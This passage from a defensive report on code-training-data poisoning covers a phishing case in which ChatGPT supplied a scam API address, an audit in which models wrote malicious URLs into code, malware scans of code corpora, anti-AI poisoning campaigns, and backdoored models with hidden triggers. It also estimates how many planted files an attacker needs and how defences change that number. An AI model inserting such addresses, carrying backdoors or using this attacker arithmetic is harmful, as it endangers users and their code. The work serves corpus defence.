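*Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, by the security firm Netcraft, reports that dozens of GitHub repositories promoted the campaign's fake service. Several fake accounts, with detailed profiles and believable coding activity, shared a trading project that used the service. Netcraft also found at least five people who had copied the malicious code into their own public projects, some apparently with the help of AI coding tools. A crawler could collect those copies even if GitHub deleted the originals.

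This is the documented case closest to deliberate poisoning through repositories. Netcraft says the attackers designed the accounts for AI training pipelines to index, but it cites no evidence from the attackers or any training set. The same repositories would also fool people searching GitHub, and SC Media describes the target as "the training data or search functions" of coding assistants. Chen and colleagues' account doesn't establish whether ChatGPT learned the address in training or found it through a web search.

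### Testing models with requests based on scam pages

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the case was a rare accident. They took two public lists of scam sites, with about 307,000 addresses in total, and found 28,570 pages that they could still read. For each page, they used a language model to generate programming prompts that included several of the page's keywords and were likely to lead another model to it. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Scout generated 265,114 prompts in all.

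Those three models and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote programs in response, without using a search engine. The researchers extracted every web address from the programs and checked it with three detection services, including Google Safe Browsing. They counted a program as malicious if any service flagged at least one address in it.

Nearly 44,000 of about 1.06 million programs were malicious by this test. The rate averaged 4.24% across the twelve pairings of prompt writer and programmer, ranging from 3.19% to 5.94%. Ordinary programmers would presumably see a much lower rate, because every prompt in the audit began with a scam page. Of the 3,150 prompts that led all four models to write malicious code, 1,991 named a known scam address or site, so the models may have copied it from the prompt.

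For a harder test, the researchers kept all 1,159 prompts that didn't name a scam site and a random 400 of those that did. Three researchers then removed any that weren't plausible programming requests, which left 1,377. About half concerned cryptocurrency, and the others covered subjects such as online shopping and web scraping. The researchers gave these prompts to seven models released in 2025.

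| Model | Malicious code, all 1,377 prompts | Malicious code, 1,035 prompts naming no scam site | Prompts blocked by a content filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 13.8% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 35.7% | 8.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 43.7% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 47.0% | 0.2% |
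| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 47.3% | 48.8% | 0.9% |

These rates are high partly because the researchers kept only prompts that had already led four other models to write malicious code. Chen and colleagues call the set a stress test and warn against treating the results as everyday rates. Refusals explain much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's low figure. On the 637 prompts that all seven models completed, Gemini wrote malicious code 22.3% of the time and GPT-5 did so 25.6% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

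General-purpose safety filters caught little of this code. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of the malicious programs, and Llama Guard 3, the best of the three filters tested, flagged 8.4%. Giving GPT-4o web search and telling it to check the addresses it wrote worked better, cutting its rate from 50% to 29%. Chen and colleagues recommend checking every address in generated code against scam databases before the user sees it.

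There seems to be no published repeat of the audit on models released in 2026, so it is unclear whether newer models do better.

### Remembered or guessed addresses

Chen and colleagues conclude that scam material has contaminated training data on a large scale, but they inferred this from the models' output and didn't inspect any training data. Their main evidence is that all four of the original models, which came from three companies, produced addresses at the same 2,029 malicious domains. We would expect this kind of overlap if the companies had all collected the same scam pages.

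However, a model can also produce an address it has never seen. The prompt writers had to use keywords from the page, so a prompt that named no scam site could still contain the name of the fake service. A model can often guess a site's address from its name. When Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, 28 of the 97 domains they suggested were unregistered, parked or without active content, apparently because the models had guessed many of them. Guessing would also help explain why the four models in the audit had far fewer full addresses in common (1,119) than domains.

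Guessing is a less convincing explanation for the $2,500 case, because the user never mentioned SolanaApis. Some of the contamination is therefore probably real, but the audit can't measure how much. A better test would compare scam sites that went online before a model's training cutoff with those that went online after it. Without a search tool, the model could only guess the later sites' addresses.

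Even if the models had learned every address in training, they may not have learned them from repositories, because scam addresses also appear on ordinary web pages, in forums and in documentation. The people who run these sites usually want to deceive other people, and nothing apart from Netcraft's claim about SolanaApis suggests that they were targeting training sets. The audit also didn't look for backdoors, which would have required comparing answers to the same request with and without a possible trigger.

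The audit shows that ordinary-looking requests can lead a deployed model to put a malicious address in working code. Hu and colleagues' pretraining backdoor also relied on a model reproducing a fixed address, so that part of their attack resembles behavior seen in a deployed model.

### Malicious files in released corpora

According to *StarCoder*, a detection tool on Hugging Face's platform flagged 654 files in the first version of The Stack as unsafe, and the builders removed them. The ClamAV scan of The Stack v2 led to the removal of 59,442 files. The higher count doesn't show that v2 was more heavily contaminated, because v2 was much larger and the builders used a different scanner.

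The detections reported in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* look like ordinary malware and spam. Plain text was the most common file type among them, with 13,281 files, followed by HTML with 11,336 and JavaScript with 10,210. One signature for harmful Visual Basic scripts accounted for 11,876 detections, and two of the ten most common signatures were for spam. *Granite Code Models* reports that IBM's team also scanned its training data with ClamAV.

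More capable scanners can find malicious repositories that nobody has reported. *MalTotal* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for risky operations, such as running a system command or sending data over a network, then extracts the surrounding code and uses a language model to assess what the code is for. The researchers ran it on about 120,000 GitHub repositories with suspicious patterns of stars, from data released by He and colleagues.

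The software flagged 1,553 repositories. Human reviewers rejected 502 as false alarms and set aside 487 whose owners described them as security research, security testing or malware collections. The other 564 were malicious and previously unknown. A corpus builder might want to exclude the 487 as well, because a model can learn from malicious code regardless of why its owner published it.

The 564 repositories were about 0.5% of those scanned, but this rate doesn't apply to GitHub as a whole, because the researchers deliberately chose a high-risk group. They also scanned live repositories, so the result doesn't show how many had reached a training corpus.

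The language model cost $338 to run. At the same price per repository, scanning the 173 million repositories in The Stack v3 would cost about $490,000. Preparing the code could be a bigger obstacle. It took about 94 seconds per repository in a smaller test, so one machine handling all 173 million one at a time would need more than 500 years.

None of these scans looked for files that teach a model to write insecure code. The counts are therefore evidence that malware gets into corpora, but they are of little use for estimating how much deliberate poison does.

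### Campaigns against AI crawlers

Some people openly try to poison training data. The best-known project, Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026 with the stated aim of damaging AI systems. According to Futurism, it supplies links that website owners can hide in their pages, and crawlers that follow them receive a practically endless stream of poisoned data. An anonymous member told The Register that the data consists of code with logic errors and other bugs, and that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

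It is unknown how many websites use Poison Fountain's links or whether any developer has trained on its data. Other software has adopted the data, including the program described in Docs.rs' *Miasma*, which sends it to crawlers along with links that lead to more of it.

Poison Fountain is an attempt at untargeted poisoning, which took at least thousands of poisoned examples in the fine-tuning experiments. Its endless supply could provide that many, but they would still have to get through deduplication and filtering. Its data also reaches crawlers through websites, so a corpus built only from GitHub wouldn't include it unless somebody copied it there. A developer who collects code from web pages is more exposed. Under earlier proposals for programmers to poison their own repositories, the poisoned code would reach GitHub crawlers directly.

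Reports of successful poisoning often involve live search rather than training. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group about data poisoning that gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026. Its example of a success is a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies, which appeared in an AI search summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a writer who published a web page that falsely ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim in less than 24 hours, which is too fast for a developer to have trained a new model on the page, so they had almost certainly found it by searching the web. Deleting such a page can stop the false answers, but it would not remove anything a model had already learned in training.

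### Why the lack of a known case proves little

None of these audits, scans and campaigns includes a confirmed case of planted repositories putting a backdoor in a deployed code model. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (CrowdStrike, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, wrote more vulnerable code when prompts contained certain political topics. The topics acted as triggers, as in a backdoor, but that doesn't show that anybody planted the behaviour. It could, for example, be a side effect of training the model to handle politics in a particular way.

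BadSeek, by contrast, is an open-source coding model deliberately backdoored to insert malicious code into some of the programs it writes. But its creator trained it directly as a demonstration and didn't use planted repositories (sshh12, 2025, *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*).

How reassuring this silence is depends on how likely it is that somebody would have found a backdoor and published the finding. If p is our initial estimate of the chance that a model has a backdoor, and d is the chance that a backdoor would be public knowledge by now, then after hearing nothing our estimate should be:

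p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If we start at 10%, silence lowers the estimate to about 1% when d is 90%, but only to about 9.5% when d is 5%.

For a well-hidden backdoor, d is probably low. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have had no warning. Even people who know that a model has a backdoor can struggle to find it. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes a contest whose organisers had reportedly used 20,000 GPU hours to put backdoors into three versions of DeepSeek-V3. Contestants had the complete models, each with 671 billion parameters. zxsimon's team had an automated assistant send the models a wide variety of prompts, but it found nothing of interest. Outsiders who test a commercial model usually can't examine its parameters and don't know whether it has a backdoor.

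Searching the training data for poison can fail too. *Winter Soldier* (2026) reports that researchers taught language models secret responses to secret prompts, although neither appeared in the training text. Poisoned tokens made up less than 0.005% of the data. The method was meant to let dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data, but an auditor who searched that data for the trigger would find nothing.

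If the name of a popular library made a backdoored model write gibberish, users would complain within hours. A backdoor that inserted an insecure setting would attract less attention, because clean models make the same mistakes. The lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence against conspicuous backdoors with common triggers, but weak evidence against backdoors that have rare triggers or produce ordinary-looking security flaws.

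Someone who found a backdoor would still have to trace it to its source, which is hard because most developers of commercial models don't publish their training data. In the SolanaApis case, the chat log, the malicious address and the fake repositories were all available, but investigators still haven't shown how the address got into ChatGPT's answer.

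## Estimating the exposure of a particular corpus

People who build a corpus can estimate its exposure before any attack is confirmed. They can estimate the chance that a planted file would reach the training set, and from that how many files an attacker would have to plant. Graf and colleagues developed this method for comments on web pages, and it works for code with a few changes.

### The method, as used on web comments

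The inclusion probability p is the product of three chances:

p = P(placed) × P(captured | placed) × P(not filtered | captured)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each chance applies only to content that got through the earlier stages. To get n poisoned documents into the training set, an attacker has to make about n/p attempts.

Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them. In their test with planted comments, the software that extracts a page's main text kept 71.9% of the comments. The filters for Dolma 3 then passed 5.5% of the pages, so the estimate is:

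p = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages.

The filtering figure looks plausible. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that rule-based and English-language filters cut a pool of 252.6 billion web documents to 38.7 billion, about 15% of the original. About 12% of the pages with comments passed similar filters, and a further quality filter then removed just over half of those.

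The 190,000 figure is harder to interpret because it counts pages tried at random, and most pages have no comments. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300. But Graf and colleagues separately found that only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. An attacker who could use only those would need to try about 820,000 pages at random. Anyone who quotes n/p therefore has to say what counts as an attempt.

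The researchers used the same method to rule out online advertisements. They examined more than a million advertising slots in stored pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl doesn't run them. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in an automated browser, most slots filled, but usually with a frame whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page's text. A few slots contained readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser. The chance of capture was effectively zero, so buying more advertisements wouldn't help.

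In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked a survival estimate against a finished corpus. They studied Nepenthes, a program that traps AI crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. They rebuilt the cleaning process for FineWeb, a web-text corpus made from Common Crawl, and it kept 3.0% of archived maze pages. Two Common Crawl snapshots from 2025 contained 36 pages from one such maze, so about one should have survived. The researchers searched the matching parts of the released corpus, more than 443 million documents, and found exactly one. This supports the estimate, but only weakly, because one survivor out of 36 is consistent with any true rate from about 0.1% to 14%.

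### Four stages for code

For a file in a public repository, the inclusion probability has four factors:

p = P(eligible) × P(online at the snapshot | eligible) × P(kept by deduplication | copied) × P(kept by filters | kept by deduplication)

A file is eligible if it meets the builder's rules on licences, stars, forks and size. If the developer trains on only part of the finished corpus, p must also be multiplied by that share.

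These chances should be much higher than for web comments, because a repository's owner controls the whole file, chooses its licence and decides how long it stays online.

The best evidence on filtering comes from a test of code from Poison Fountain, the service that feeds faulty code to AI crawlers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 of its responses in August 2026 and ran the 1,003 that were code through a reconstruction of StarCoder 2's cleaning process. The process kept 93.6% of them, compared with 95.0% of 2,000 unfiltered files from GitHub, a difference that could be due to chance.

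Three reviewers checked 164 of the code samples by hand and found defects in 66.5%, mostly broken logic or misuse of a real library function. Cleaning barely lowered the defect rate, since 65.2% of the samples that passed it were defective. Files from the TrojanPuzzle attack passed at a rate at most 3.3 percentage points lower than their clean originals.

Poison Fountain sends its code to websites, so this test assumes that somebody uploads the code to GitHub. This assumption is realistic because a tool called Slopinator already packages poisoned code into repositories and uploads them.

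But 93.6% isn't the inclusion probability for such a file, because it doesn't account for eligibility or timing and barely accounts for deduplication. The reconstructed process removes near-duplicates, but a sample of 2,000 files contains few of the copies that exist across GitHub. Tu and colleagues lost about 40% of their files when they deduplicated a full corpus.

### A worked example

Suppose one corpus, called Broad, accepts nearly every public repository, keeps one file from each group of near-copies and applies simple quality filters. Another, called Strict, accepts only repositories with at least ten stars and 100 days of history, then keeps only files that a model classifies as containing useful algorithms. An attacker publishes poisoned files in new repositories under a permissive licence and leaves them online. The files differ from one another and from existing code.

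| Stage | Broad | Strict | Source of the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 0.95 | 0.05 | Assumed |
| Online at the snapshot | 0.80 | 0.80 | Assumed |
| Kept by deduplication | 0.90 | 0.90 | Assumed |
| Kept by filters | 0.90 | 0.12 | Assumed, guided by Tu and colleagues and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues |
| Inclusion probability | 0.62 | 0.0043 | Product of the four |
| Files to plant for 250 survivors | about 410 | about 58,000 | 250/p |
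| Files to plant for 2,500 survivors | about 4,100 | about 580,000 | 2,500/p |

The two filter values are close to published figures. Tu and colleagues kept 7.11 billion of 7.8 billion files (91%) in general cleaning, and about 12% of the files in 11 languages when they later selected algorithmic code.

The attacker needs about 140 times as many files for Strict as for Broad. At 50 files per repository, 58,000 files would fill about 1,160 new repositories, and only about 58 of them would meet the rules on stars and history.

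Because the factors are multiplied together, halving any one of them doubles the number of files needed, so the factor we know least about matters most. The next table varies one factor at a time, over ranges that are also assumed, and keeps the others at their original values.

| Factor varied | Range in Broad | Files for 250 | Range in Strict | Files for 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 0.80 to 1 | 480 to 390 | 0.01 to 1 | 290,000 to 2,900 |
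| Online at the snapshot | 0.30 to 1 | 1,080 to 320 | 0.30 to 1 | 154,000 to 46,000 |
| Kept by deduplication | 0.06 to 1 | 6,100 to 370 | 0.06 to 1 | 870,000 to 52,000 |
| Kept by filters | 0.80 to 0.95 | 460 to 380 | 0.04 to 0.90 | 174,000 to 7,700 |

For Broad, deduplication affects the estimate most. The value of 0.06 assumes that only one of 16 near-copies survives, as could happen to the poisoned files in Aghakhani and colleagues' experiment. If the files are all different, no plausible change to the other factors raises the estimate much above 1,000.

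The estimate for Strict is most sensitive to eligibility. Most of Strict's apparent protection comes from the 5% figure, which assumes that the attacker starts with new repositories. An attacker who had hijacked accounts with established projects could have an eligibility close to 1 and would need about 2,900 files, although the real owners might notice and remove some.

The 12% selection rate for filtering is also an average over all kinds of code. A classifier labelled 53% of Tu and colleagues' Python files as general tools and only 3.7% as mainly algorithms. A planted file's chance of selection could be far above or below 12%, depending on the kind of program.

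### Measuring the chances with marked files

A corpus team can replace several of these assumptions with measurements by tracking harmless files through its own cleaning process:

1. Make a private copy of the raw corpus. Nothing goes onto GitHub, where other developers might collect it.
2. Add harmless programs, each with an invented repository, owner, licence, creation date and star count. The pipeline needs these details because some of its rules depend on them.
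3. Keep a separate list of the added files.
4. Run the normal cleaning process and count how many are left after each stage.
5. Delete the test copy, so that no marked file reaches a model.

The choice of mark can affect the result. A file's hash stops matching once a cleaning step edits the file. A strange string inside the file might cause a quality filter to drop the file, or privacy software might wrongly flag the string as a password and replace it. An identifier in the file's metadata avoids both problems if the pipeline keeps it through every stage. An invented function name that looks ordinary can serve as a backup.

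The test should include original files, groups of near-copies, and lightly edited copies of well-known code, because deduplication treats these differently. Each type also needs a comparison group of ordinary files, so the team can tell whether a filter removes the planted files in particular or drops many files of that kind.

The deduplication test has to use the whole corpus, or at least an index of it. Teams without their own crawl can use the unfiltered release of The Stack v3. Hugging Face kept the near-copies in that release, labelled each group of them, and listed every repository's owner, creation date and stars. The release still contains personal data and working passwords, so a test copy needs tight access controls.

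The team can't use marked files to estimate how many planted repositories would be online at the snapshot, because it adds those files after the crawl. Instead, it can take a list of repositories that existed before the crawl and count how many the crawler copied. For the first version of The Stack, the crawler copied about 62%. Using published lists of malicious repositories would give a more relevant figure, though mostly for malware that people had noticed.

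### How many marked files to use

Cochran's formula, a standard rule for sample sizes, gives the number of files N needed to estimate a survival rate p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence:

N = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

Estimating a rate near 50% with a margin of 5 percentage points requires a sample size N of about 384. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used this formula to decide how many documents to check by hand. About 400 marked files would be enough for a corpus like Broad.

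A test of 400 files would be far too small for Strict. With a true survival rate of 0.43%, it would leave one or two survivors, and quite often none. When no files survive, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of files tested. For 400 files, that is 0.75%, and at that rate an attacker would need about 33,000 files to get 250 into the corpus, so a test with no survivors doesn't show that the corpus is safe.

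When the survival rate is low, the precision of the estimate depends on the number of marked files that survive. About 100 survivors give an estimate within roughly 20% of the true rate. For Strict, getting that many would take about 23,000 marked files. Testing the stages separately requires fewer files. If 1,000 files enter the final filter and 12% pass, the margin is about 2 percentage points. Those 1,000 should be files that passed the earlier stages, because the formula uses the filter's survival rate for such files.

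The marked files should also come from many repositories, because files in one repository tend to survive or disappear together and so provide less information than the same number of unrelated files. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of files per repository and r measures how closely outcomes within a repository agree. With 50 files per repository and an assumed r of 0.1, 400 marked files provide about as much information as 68 independent ones.

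### What five defences would change

The next table adds one defence at a time to Broad. The effects on planted files are assumptions. An unprepared attacker doesn't know about the defence, while a prepared one has planned for it. For 2,500 surviving files, the numbers are ten times as high.

| Defence | Assumed effect on an unprepared attacker | Files for 250, unprepared | Files for 250, prepared | Clean data lost |
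|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 410 | 410 | None |
| Exclude repositories less than 180 days old | Removes half of the planted files | 810 | 410, planted earlier | About 7% of repositories |
| Keep only files that are identical in two snapshots 180 days apart | Removes 60% of the planted files | 1,020 | 410, planted earlier | 20% of files (assumed) |
| Accept at most 50 files per owner | Leaves about 31 files from one account | Out of reach with one account | 410, from nine accounts | At least 47% of files |
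| Keep the best-documented copy | None on original files | 410 | 410 | No extra files, but some newer versions |
| Record file hashes | None on files that are already poisoned | 410 | 410 | None if the builder stores the files |

The six-month waiting period excludes few repositories. Kocetkov and colleagues' list of repositories grew by about 30 million names a year on average, so half a year's growth would be about 7% of the 224 million repositories in The Stack v3. The share may be higher if people now create repositories faster. The excluded code is also the newest. The rule only delays a patient attacker, though it gives other people six months to report the repository.

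Comparing two snapshots removes everything that the waiting period removes, plus recent changes to older projects. It would catch a file altered through a hijacked account shortly before the crawl. Graf and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for web pages, but they would flag new comments as riskier without necessarily deleting them. Builders of code corpora could do the same, or use the older version of a changed file, which would lose less data than the assumed 20%.

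The cap per owner has to be low to be useful, so it removes a lot of data. A cap of 1,000 files wouldn't stop someone from planting 410. Tu and colleagues' finished corpus has about 47 files for each repository that passed screening. Assuming the average owner has two repositories, a cap of 50 would remove at least 47% of the files, and more in practice because some owners have far more code than others. Applying the cap only to new owners would remove fewer files, but wouldn't restrict hijacked accounts.

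An attacker could also lightly edit files from real projects instead of writing new ones. If deduplication chooses at random between the original and the altered copy, half of the altered files survive, and the attacker needs about 730 of them. Deduplication could instead keep the best-documented copy, the one whose history independent records support. If that reduces the share of altered files that survive to an assumed 5%, the attacker needs about 7,300. The corpus loses no extra files, because deduplication keeps one file from each group either way.

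The Stack v3 already includes part of this defence. Hugging Face ranks near-copies by stars, then forks, then licence, and breaks remaining ties in favour of the repository created first. If an altered copy and its original tie on the first three, the original stays. But favouring older copies can also keep outdated code.

Recorded hashes guard against later changes to a file but not against poison already in it. They also help with cleaning up after poisoning, because in The Stack v3's unfiltered release a file's hash leads to every repository that contains an exact copy. A hash search works poorly when every poisoned file is different, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that each confirmed defect appeared only once in their 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain.

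### Errors that distort the estimate

The effects of two defences can't simply be multiplied, because both may remove the same files. In the table, 50% of planted files survive the waiting period and 40% survive the comparison of snapshots. A repository that is too new for the waiting period is also missing from the earlier snapshot, so 40% of planted files survive both defences, and the attacker needs about 1,020 files. Multiplying the two rates would give 20% and overestimate the number of files needed at about 2,000.

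Cleaning stages can also depend on each other. Soldaini and colleagues compared which web documents each of their filters removed and found that the overlap was generally small, but deduplication and one set of quality rules tended to remove different documents, especially in the most irregular text. The quality rules removed random strings, which deduplication missed because no two were alike.

A team that measures each stage separately on a mixed set of planted files can misjudge how many survive the whole pipeline. Suppose half the files are unique gibberish, which always passes deduplication and never passes the quality filter. The other half are tidy near-copies, of which 10% pass deduplication and all pass the filter. On average, deduplication keeps 55% of the files and the filter keeps 50%. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of 27.5% surviving both stages, but only 5% do. Teams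 can avoid this error by following the same files through every stage and reporting each type separately.

Another common error is to calculate the required number of poisoned files from a fine-tuning percentage. In a corpus of 300 million files, the 0.2% used in the CodeGen experiments would be 600,000 files. With Broad's inclusion probability, an attacker would have to plant nearly a million files to reach that number, and the team might conclude that it had nothing to worry about. If the attack needs only 250 surviving files, the attacker would have to plant only 410.

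Getting poisoned files into the training data also doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured which files survived cleaning but didn't train a model on them. Souly and colleagues put 100 poisoned documents directly into the training data, and the attack still failed. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training data in all their main runs, but for poison written as statements of fact, the success rate within 32 attempts ranged from 2.1% to 92.7%, depending on the trigger and model size.

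No one yet knows how many files it takes to make a model write insecure code, so a corpus team should calculate n/p for several values of n. If the attack needed 50,000 surviving files, for example, someone targeting Broad would have to plant about 81,000.
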